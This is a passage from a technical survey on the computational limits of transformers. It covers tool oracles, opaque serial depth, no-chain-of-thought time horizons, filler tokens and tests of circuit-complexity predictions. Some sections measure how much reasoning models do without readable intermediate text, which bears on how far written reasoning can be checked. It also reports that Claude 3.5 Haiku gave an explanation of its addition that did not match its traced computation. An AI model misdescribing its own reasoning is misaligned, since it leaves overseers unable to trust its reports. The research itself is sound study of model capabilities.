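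### Tools as oracles

*Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles* (Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande, 2026) uses oracles in the more general sense of complexity theory. An oracle answers any instance of a given problem in a single step, and theorists ask what a weaker machine can do with one. This separates the computation inside the tool from the work left to the model, which has to choose the questions and use the answers.

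They show that this remaining work can be very light. Suppose a tool can only check whether a delivery route of length at most k exists, and the model must find the length of the shortest route. If that length is a whole number from 1 to a million, the model can test 500,000, then about 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the result, and finish after 20 calls. In general, the number of calls grows with log B(n), where B(n) is the largest possible value, and a constant-depth softmax transformer can do all the work between calls.

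They also show that, under similar resource bounds, transformers with tools are strictly more powerful than the logarithmic-depth transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal studied.

How much an oracle adds depends on which one the theorist chooses. An oracle that decided whether any program stops would let a transformer solve problems that no computer can. A more realistic model of an interpreter is an oracle that runs a given program on a given input for a polynomial number of steps and returns the output. The problem it solves is P-complete.

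With this oracle, a transformer can solve any problem in P by writing a constant number of tokens, provided the interpreter can read the input from a file. Each such problem has a program of fixed length that solves it, and the model writes only that program. Without a tool, a transformer that writes a constant or even a logarithmic number of tokens stays inside TC0. The interpreter therefore raises the limit from TC0 to P when the model may write only a short text. It adds no class when the model may write a chain of polynomial length, because such a chain already suffices for every problem in P.

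### Memory that can grow

The kind of memory a tool has matters most for models with little memory of their own. A recurrent model reads text one token at a time and keeps only a fixed number of bits about what it has read. With B bits, it has at most 2ᴮ internal states, so it is a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages.

In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) connect a finite-precision recurrent model to a tool in a loop like the one in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025). The model writes a command between special markers, and the tool's reply is added to the text. They prove that if the tool has a fixed, finite memory and a finite set of commands and replies, the model can compute nothing with it that a larger model couldn't compute without it. The larger model stores both the original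 model's state s and the tool's state m, and updates the pair (s, m) itself. This takes about log₂ M extra bits for a tool with M possible states. A pocket calculator that holds two 12-digit numbers has about 10²⁴ states, so a model could replace the calculator with about 80 more bits.

The memory, commands and replies must all be finite. Otherwise, a tool could do unlimited computation on a long command while keeping only one bit of memory.

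A small recurrent model can simulate any Turing machine if it has a tool with an unbounded tape, even if the tool can only read a cell, write a cell or move one cell left or right. The tape also helps with finite tasks. To compare two n-bit strings without a tool, the model needs at least 2ⁿ states, because it must remember the first string while it reads the second. A single model of constant size can compare strings of any length if it uses the tape to check them bit by bit.

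Neither result transfers directly to transformers, whose context grows as they write and can serve as the tape. The results also don't measure practical value. A laptop has finite memory, so its Python interpreter is formally a finite-state tool, but a recurrent model would need about 128 billion extra bits of state to simulate an interpreter with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that transformers too need outside memory when inputs can be arbitrarily long. When n is large enough, a fixed-precision transformer cannot distinguish a sum of n ones from some longer sum of ones, so it cannot do arithmetic at every length, even with chain of thought.

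They also consider softmax transformers with exact real numbers. Changing one token of an input of length n changes the output vector of a transformer with L layers by at most

C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n,

where C depends only on the transformer. Softmax spreads attention over the whole text, so each token's influence shrinks as the text grows. Now suppose that the model has to prefer each token it writes by at least some fixed margin. If one plus sign in a very long sum becomes a minus sign, the change is too small to overcome the margin, so the next token is the same as before. The two texts still differ in only one place, so the following token is the same too, and so on to the end of the chain. The model therefore gives the same answer to both sums, and at least one answer is wrong.

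This result doesn't contradict the earlier proof that chains of polynomial length reach P, because that proof lets precision grow with log n and uses idealised attention that can put all its weight on one position. This result also matters little for real prompts, because with 80 layers and C = 1, the bound drops below 1 only for inputs longer than about 10²¹² tokens.

Qiao and colleagues then define an agent that can simulate any Turing machine. One transformer decides whether to continue, another carries out a single step, and simple tools fetch the relevant part of an external memory and write the result back. Each call to a transformer produces only a short output, however long the computation. The tools find the right position again, which Kraus and colleagues identified as the obstacle to longer inputs. The agent saves little or no writing, because it still calls a transformer for every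 step of the Turing machine.

They tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The agent used one model call to choose the next operation and another to compute it, while its tools only moved text around. At 30 operators, the agent beat a single response with written reasoning by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, it sometimes did no better or did worse. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air made 341 mathematical errors in single responses and 126 as an agent, but failures such as badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90.

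A theorem about unbounded inputs cannot explain failures at 30 operators. The model did all the arithmetic in both conditions, so the improvement probably came from giving it one small operation at a time. The agent also made many more model calls, and the comparison did not control for that.

### Three predictions

Under Prediction A, the advantage of code over a direct answer should grow with problem size for operations outside TC0. A fixed number of layers eventually becomes too few, while a loop can run for as many steps as the problem needs. This assumes the usual conjectures about complexity classes. A growing gap is not enough to confirm the prediction, since Koplow and colleagues also found one on tasks inside TC0. A good test would compare two tasks that differ in the circuit depth they require and in little else, such as adding n numbers modulo 60 and composing n even permutations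 of five objects. Both have 60 states, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, only composing the permutations is outside TC0, so the gap should grow faster for that task.

Prediction B is that when code is compared with chain of thought, complexity class should matter less than the number of steps and the error rate per step. A model that writes the new state after every step needs n steps for either of the two 60-state tasks. Code should therefore help about equally with both, unless one kind of step is more error-prone. It should help much more with squaring a 20-digit number 10,000 times than with composing 20 permutations, even though nobody has proved that the repeated squaring is outside TC0.

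Prediction C is that the asymptotic bounds have no bearing on problems of small, fixed size. A 3 × 3 determinant or a list of five permutations is a finite problem that a large enough lookup table can answer. If models do badly on such problems without code, the cause must be something else, such as what they learned in training or how they split numbers into tokens. Success at these sizes would not count against the bounds either.

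## How much computation do current models manage before the first written token?

Prediction A compares code with direct answers, so testing it requires some idea of how much a model can compute before it writes anything. The TC0 bound doesn't provide one, because it applies equally to a model with 26 layers and a model with 80. Researchers have instead counted the operations in actual architectures, compared models' direct answers with the time people need for the same problems, and examined the vectors inside a forward pass.

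### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations the model can carry out without passing through a readable intermediate result. In a standard transformer, every written token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, even if the chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens.

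To count it, they treat the model as a circuit whose wires carry numbers of fixed precision instead of single bits. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger of two, or apply a function such as the exponential to one. Adding k numbers therefore costs log₂ k gates of depth, rounded up. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies its nonlinear function, which costs 2.
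- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), which costs 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), which costs 3.

A network's depth is formally the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function with size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so all published values are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

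Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, get a depth of only 1,954 for the same 1-billion-parameter model. Their gates may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several operations, and they cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Depths are therefore comparable only under the same counting rules. In 22 of the model's 26 layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 73 to the depth. The other four cover the full context of 32,768 tokens and add 79 each, because summing 64 times as many terms takes six more rounds. Choosing the output token adds another 32.

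For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 80 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a 256,000-token window, this comes to 80 × 83 = 6,640. Doubling the length of the vectors adds 320, while doubling the number of layers adds 6,640.

Most of the operations in a depth of 6,640 are rounds of addition inside long sums, and a layer may need all 83 of its operations for what earlier sections counted as one lookup, so this depth does not mean that the model can take 6,640 steps of reasoning. The measure can also be badly misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a normalisation procedure runs twice in each of 61 layers and adds about 100 to the depth each time, or about 12,200 in all, although it handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues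 call this a flaw in their definition.

The measure is more useful for comparing architectures. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the length of the vectors.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that reasons in text | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from each token to the next | At most (L + T) · log D |
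| Block of layers repeated k times for each token | k times the depth of the block |
| Latent reasoning for C steps | C · L · (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept from one query to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Some recurrent models are much shallower than the second row allows. Mamba can be written as a loop that updates its state one token at a time, but a parallel method can compute the same states with only a logarithmic increase in depth. This makes Mamba only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

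Which tokens count as readable is a matter of judgement. Sheffield and colleagues accept any token that got its meaning from pre-training on human text, even if later training has made the chain of thought hard to follow, but they exclude newly invented symbols. The choice hardly matters for a direct answer, because there is no intermediate text.

No open-weight model that uses chain of thought exceeds 17,000 by their count. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If that relationship holds and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

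### Time horizons for direct answers

A trained model may use less depth than the upper bound allows. One way to estimate how much it uses is to find the hardest questions it can answer directly, without first writing out any reasoning, and measure how long they take people. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could directly answer about half of the easy mathematics problems that take a person around 3.5 minutes.

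*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, extended this work to more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other fields. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarise the method ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 of 2019 to GPT-5.5 of 2026, with prompts and output formats that prevented any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the success rate,

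P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a + b·ln t)),

where t is the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, and a and b are the fitted constants. The time horizon is the t at which P equals one half, which is e^(a/b).

For GPT-5.5, the horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). The trend was roughly the same when Ward and colleagues left out any one model or used only questions with measured human times. They cite a doubling time of 182 days for programming tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and the researchers attribute most of the later gains to written reasoning.

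A second measure uses tokens instead of human time. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempted each question eight times, and a question's difficulty is the fewest reasoning tokens used in any successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubles every 437 days (341 to 571). The narrower interval may overstate the precision, because the calculation allows for errors in the human times but not in the token counts.

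Neither human time nor o3-mini's token count measures serial depth. Human time is closer to total work, as in the example of one person adding 1,024 numbers. o3-mini writes its 1,500 tokens in sequential forward passes, but much of that text may restate the question, check earlier results or work through steps that could run in parallel. So when GPT-5.5 answers such a question directly, it has not necessarily compressed 1,500 dependent steps into one pass.

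The estimates of human time are a further weakness. For some benchmarks, the researchers had measured times or ran small trials, but for the rest they relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, which saw examples of human times. Heavy arithmetic also counts as quick because people are allowed a calculator. Some questions test factual recall, which may take a person a while but require only a lookup from a model. Ward and colleagues think the headline figure tracks reasoning well but imperfectly. The horizon might also be too low, because a model trained to reason at length may do badly when forced to answer at once.

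The growth rates suggest that extra layers explain only part of the improvement, though developers do not publish the depth of most leading models. On the open-weight trend, depth would take three and a half years to double. A horizon that doubles every 373 days grows about tenfold in that time. The rest of the gain presumably comes from wider layers, more stored knowledge and better use of existing layers.

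GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a possible exception. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, on the *Think Fast* questions. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. The median forecast for 2028 in *Think Fast* was only about 7 minutes. The first estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks. Leaving those benchmarks out gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low, according to the same paper.

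Astra improved greatly on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as computing hashes and following a chain of lookups. Fortune (2026) describes reports that the model uses recurrent depth (looping). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase in depth possible.

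Doubling a model's depth allows a chain of computation twice as long if every step depends on the last. If the model can instead combine items in pairs, doubling the depth squares the number of items it can handle. Extra depth could therefore explain the jump from 3 minutes to perhaps 15 or 40, but so could better training. Finding out which caused it would require comparing models that differ only in depth.

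### Repeated questions and filler tokens

Giving a model the question twice can improve its direct answers. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and never made them significantly worse. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% on a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50.

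The second copy adds no serial depth, because the model can process the whole prompt in one forward pass. It helps because each token in a decoder can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the first copy of the list without information about which name it will have to return. Every token of the second copy can draw on the complete first copy, including the question. Some failures at direct answering therefore come from the order of the prompt and would be misleading evidence that a model has too few layers. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, and the researchers note that such reasoning often starts by restating the question anyway.

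Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, are the practical counterpart of the padding tokens in the theorems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than without it. Greenblatt later found gains in newer models, with no special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his result that counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

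They also tested open-weight models on four tasks. In one, for example, the model must add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In another, it is given a chain of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and must calculate 3da − 79. The table shows accuracy without filler and with an effective amount of it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add a given number | 54% → 72% | – | – |
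| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. One large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

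Leviathan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3 and found that padding the prompt with dots did not help. Their results seem to contradict those of Brauer and colleagues, but they told the models to ignore the dots, while Brauer and colleagues first showed five worked examples that contained filler. The tasks also differed, so a model's failure to benefit from filler in one test is weak evidence of what it can do in another.

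Kimi K2.5 also wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when given examples and told not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. Like padding, this filler carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

### Intermediate results inside the forward pass

Brauer and colleagues looked for the missing steps with the logit lens, a method that converts a vector from a middle layer into token predictions as if it came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers over a row of ten dots, the first number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer, if the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

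To check that the answer depends on these vectors, the researchers replaced those at 100 dots with the ones the model had stored there for a different question. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The vectors therefore influence the answer, but the model evidently has other ways to reach it.

Of the four tasks, the equations are closest to a serial computation. In the example above, the model has to pass through 51, 102, 81 and 243 to reach 164. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successively later layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared immediately before the model wrote it down. Filler gives the model more positions to work with at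 each layer, in line with the theory of padding, but the model still has to complete the chain in one pass. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, yet without filler it completed this chain of four operations less than a third of the time, so its usable depth on this task is far below any count of its gates.

The order of the layers can cause errors. Biran and colleagues, cited by Brauer and colleagues, studied questions that chain two facts, such as who the mother of a particular song's singer is. The models identified the singer in early layers and looked up the mother in later ones. When the researchers copied a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the wrong answers became right. This is unusually direct evidence of a depth limit in trained models, because the intervention gave them more layers to work with but no new facts. Models might also avoid the problem by finding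 the first fact sooner, so the limit depends on how training arranged the computation as well as on the number of layers.

The logit lens shows only information that resembles the model's vocabulary, so it would not reveal a computation in some other form. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, and seeing a clear sequence of steps on these tasks does not guarantee seeing one on harder mathematics.

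### Shortcuts in place of simulation

Models also save depth by replacing a step-by-step method with a parallel one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, by Liu and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a way of simulating an automaton with far fewer layers than input symbols. Every automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth, and automata that involve only solvable groups have one of constant depth, for reasons given in earlier sections.

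Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a range of automata, and the models learned shortcuts that were accurate on inputs like those in training but unreliable on others. On parity, for example, accuracy fell when the strings were longer or contained an unusual number of 1s. One likely reason is that the model counts the 1s and then has to map each count to "odd" or "even". If a count of 80 was rare in training, the model may not have learned that 80 is even. A program that flips one bit for every 1 avoids this problem because it doesn't use the count. A model can therefore give direct answers with high accuracy while using a method that works only over a limited range.

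In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that models trained or fine-tuned to compose permutations used one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring permutations into longer and longer groups from layer to layer, much like the theoretical construction. Others first computed whether the total permutation was even or odd, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used a similar grouping method to choose among the rest. Models that used the first method tended to learn faster and do better on longer sequences.

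Neither method tracks the objects one move at a time, so a model can answer correctly without carrying out a long chain of steps. The second method also makes partial success hard to interpret. With five objects, a model that determines only whether the permutation is even or odd can narrow 120 arrangements to 60 and beat chance without composing any permutations. That advantage would disappear on a test restricted to even permutations.

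Claude 3.5 Haiku also splits addition into parallel computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how the model computes 36 + 59. One group of internal features estimated the total at roughly 92, while another registered that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the traced computation.

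*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found a related mechanism in three smaller models. The models represent a number by both its size and its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, the position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. The circuit for multiplying many integers similarly represents numbers by their remainders modulo small primes.

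The parts run in parallel, so these methods need little depth, but they need more precision as the numbers grow. For a two-digit sum, the last digit and an estimate within about 4 are enough to determine the answer. For the sum of two 20-digit numbers, an estimate with a similar relative error determines only the first digit or two, and the model needs another way to find the digits between those and the last.

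## Do the bounds predict which tasks models fail without written steps?

The TC0 bound poorly predicts which tasks a model will fail when it answers directly. In the broadest test so far, Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories of transformers predict about 19 tasks and compared the predictions with trained models' performance. Seventeen of the 19 tasks are easy according to the TC0 theory. Small transformers trained on each task solved only 8 of those 17, and pretrained language models solved only 2 of the 15 they attempted.

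### Nineteen tasks

Each task comes in different sizes n. The simplest require combining all n bits of a string, for example to decide whether every bit is 1, whether at least half are (majority), or whether an odd number are (parity). Others require looking up positions named in the question, combining a few hidden positions that the model must discover during training, adding binary numbers, or tracking nested brackets. In the "hop" tasks, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and moves to the symbol after it, one or more times. In the string b a d c a, one hop leads from the final a to d. In the graph tasks, the model decides whether a list of links contains a particular link, or whether a path joins two nodes.

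Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

- Same length: they trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on a single task and size, up to n = 256, with up to 65,536 examples.
- Longer inputs: they trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.
- Pretrained models: they gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of the task and three worked examples, with reasoning switched off and sizes up to 128.

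The score for most tasks was normalised accuracy, (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On a balanced yes-or-no task, 95% accuracy becomes a score of 90%. For brackets and addition, the score was the share of answers that were entirely correct, with no adjustment. A task counted as solved if the best training run, or the best pretrained model, reached 90% at the largest size.

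| Task | TC0 | C-RASP | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | Easy | Easy | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Majority | Easy | Easy | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Parity | Easy | Hard | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Look up one position | Easy | Hard | Solved | – | Failed |
| Look up a few bits, take their AND or OR | Easy | Hard | Failed | – | Failed |
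| Look up a few bits, take their parity | Easy | Hard | Failed | – | Failed |
| AND or OR of a few hidden positions | Easy | Easy | Solved | Solved | – |
| Parity of a few hidden positions | Easy | Easy | Solved | Solved | – |
| Add two binary numbers | Easy | Hard | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| One bracket type, limited nesting | Easy | Easy | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| One bracket type, unlimited nesting | Easy | Easy | Failed | Solved | Failed |
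| Two bracket types, limited nesting | Easy | Easy | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| Two bracket types, unlimited nesting | Easy | Hard | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| One hop | Easy | Hard | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Two hops | Easy | Hard | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Three hops | Easy | Hard | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Is this link in the graph? | Easy | Hard | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Is there a directed path? | Hard | Hard | Failed | Failed | Failed |
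| Is there an undirected path? | Hard | Hard | Failed | Failed | Failed |

"Failed" often means that a model solved the smaller sizes but not the largest. In the first experiment, for example, models reached n = 64 on the task with one bracket type and unlimited nesting. The "solved" result for longer inputs comes from one training run out of five, in one of the 27 combinations.

### Why predictions of failure did better

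The next table shows how often each theory was right. The last row gives the score for predicting failure on every task, a comparison that Altabaa and colleagues do not make.

| Theory | What makes a task easy | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | A pattern that needs no counting in cycles, such as odd and even | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
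| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A short program that counts earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Massively parallel computation | A few rounds of messages between many small machines | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Bounded attention prefix oracle | Little information has to pass from any first part of the text to the rest | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
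| Sensitivity | The answer depends on few input bits, on average | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| (Always predict failure) | – | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

TC0 does worse than the last row in all three experiments. C-RASP beats it for the small transformers but not for the pretrained models.

Predictions of failure were right much more often than predictions of success, and Altabaa and colleagues give two reasons. Under some theories, a task counts as easy because someone has designed weights that solve it, but training may never find those weights. Other theories, including TC0, only set an upper limit, so "easy" means only that the limit doesn't rule the task out. Models also failed most tasks, which favours any theory that often predicts failure. C-RASP predicted failure for 12 tasks and TC0 for 2, but C-RASP's predictions of success were also more accurate, with 6 of 7 right in the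 first experiment against 8 of 17 for TC0.

The two failures that TC0 predicts, both on the path problems, occurred in every experiment. However, depth may not be why the small transformers failed. They failed even on graphs of only eight nodes. They also didn't learn to tell whether a link was in the list, which a constant-depth circuit can easily check and which a model would need to do to follow a path.

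Small transformers did learn to find links when the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every link in training as a match or not. They solved every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. The new order may have helped as much as the labels, because a decoder that reads the question first can compare each link with the question immediately.

The result for binary addition is similar. A circuit without majority gates can add, yet small transformers managed only short numbers. Their accuracy varied widely between runs and improved with more data, so the difficulty was probably in learning to add. The experiment is also not quite a fair test of the theories, which cover checking a proposed sum, while the models had to produce one.

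The pretrained models failed majority and single lookups at n = 128, although a four-layer transformer can learn both at n = 256. Their failures reflect what they learned, and perhaps how they split text into tokens, more than the limits of the architecture. The best current models are considerably better at answering directly than any of these five, so they would probably fail fewer tasks.

With written steps, the length and format of the answer mattered more than the task's circuit class. When Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to n = 128, including the path problems, the only ones believed to be outside TC0. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks, all inside TC0. The bracket failures probably come from the answer format, which at n = 128 required 257 lists of permitted next symbols, all correct. On binary addition,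 between 3% and 25% of answers, depending on the format, hit the token limit and counted as wrong, but leaving them out would not have changed any grade.

### C-RASP and its blind spot

C-RASP, the counting language that appeared earlier in the work on longer chains of thought, starts from what a transformer can do instead of what it can't. In the basic version, a program gives each position i some true-or-false values and some whole numbers. Its only way to move information between positions is to count:

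C(i) = #[j ≤ i : B(j)],

the number of positions up to i at which property B holds. The program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values with AND and NOT. An attention head that gives every earlier position equal weight computes the fraction of positions with property B, which is enough to compare counts. Every C-RASP program therefore translates into a transformer, and a program for a task proves that some transformer can do it.

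Majority needs one comparison, between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. To test whether brackets of one type are balanced, the program checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. The same check fails for two types, because a string such as ( [ ) ] has the right counts but the wrong nesting. Parity is impossible too, because the language has no way to test whether a count is odd or even.

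C-RASP wrongly predicted failure on single lookups and on one hop. Small transformers learned both, and one hop carried over to longer inputs in 5 of the 27 combinations. Real attention can pick out a position by its content, which a head with equal weights cannot do. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this difference can be exponential. One softmax head can look up a value in a table of 2ᵐ entries using vectors of only m + 2 numbers, while a C-RASP program must have a size of at least order 2ᵐ/m. For a table of about a million entries (m = 20), the head needs vectors of 22 numbers, and the program needs at least on the order of 50,000 counting steps.

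### Three groups of the same size

This collection is a weak test of whether depth is the limit, because only two of its tasks are outside TC0. Merrill and colleagues designed a cleaner test using the two 60-state machines described earlier, addition modulo 60 and even permutations of five objects (A5). They added a third group with 60 elements. Each element combines one of the 12 even permutations of four objects with a number modulo 5. The order of composition matters in this group, as it does in A5, but the group is solvable, so composing its elements is in TC0.

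| Group | Does order matter? | Composition in TC0? | Did transformers need more layers for longer sequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Even permutations of four objects with a number modulo 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A5 | Yes | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Yes |

The models had to give the running result after every element, which made learning as easy as possible. The training data included all 3,600 pairs of elements. For each sequence length, Merrill and colleagues recorded the fewest layers a model needed to get at least 90% of test sequences entirely right. A recurrent network needed only one layer for all three groups at every length tested.

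The bound predicts the result for A5 but not the result for the third group. At a given depth, transformers did at least as well on the third group as on A5, but they still needed more layers as the sequences grew. In practice, the need for more layers depended on whether order matters, whereas the complexity classes separate solvable from non-solvable groups. Merrill and colleagues suggest two explanations. Transformers may be unable to use the constant-depth method for the third group, because they probably cannot compute everything in TC0, or they may be able to use it but fail to learn it. Combining neighbours in pairs works for any group, so training could settle on that method even where a shallower one exists.

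The experiment also exposes a weakness in the test proposed earlier for Prediction A, which compared addition modulo 60 with A5. If code helped more with A5, the reason could be that the order of multiplication matters in A5, not that A5 is outside TC0. The test needs the third group as a control.

Results from newer architectures support the role of depth, but they again show that training doesn't always make use of it. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) has models track a point on a sphere through a series of rotations. This is a geometric version of the A5 problem, since the same 60 operations are the rotations of a dodecahedron. Errors fell as transformers and two other parallel architectures got deeper, but the other two stopped improving beyond six layers, and deep transformers trained inconsistently. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) presents an architecture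 that updates its state nonlinearly from token to token and solves the A5 task with one or two layers. The linear models in the same comparison needed more layers for longer sequences.

### Parity and sensitivity

In an experiment by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers failed parity even at n = 8, which allows only 256 strings. Each string appeared about 256 times among the 65,536 training examples, and training went through the full set eight times, yet accuracy on the training data stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. A table with 256 entries would solve the task, so a limit that applies only as inputs grow can't be the cause. C-RASP, AC0 and the star-free theory all correctly predicted failure, but they rely on limits of that kind and so don't explain this result.

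Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer a better explanation. A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. High sensitivity causes trouble in the following way:

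1. Attention averages over the text, so flipping one of n bits typically changes the vectors at other positions by only about 1/n.
2. To reverse its answer after any flip, the model has to amplify that small change. It can use large weights, or layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries and so magnifies small differences when the spread is small.
3. For parity, the amplification must increase as the input gets longer.
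4. The same amplification magnifies any small error in the weights.

"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights ruins the output once the input is long enough. With the correct answers coded as 1 and −1, the average squared error rises to about that of a model that always outputs 0. Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated from other good solutions. Training is unlikely to reach them, because it moves the weights in small steps that should each reduce the error. This claim about training is plausible but not part of the proof, which covers the possible solutions and not the path that training takes.

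In Hahn and Rofin's experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer. Those for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length. During training on 25-bit parity, the error fell suddenly to zero and the model's fragility jumped at the same moment. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed, but the successful ones show that a transformer can learn parity on 25 bits. The failure at 8 bits must therefore depend partly on the training recipe, which used one learning rate and 2,048 steps for every task.

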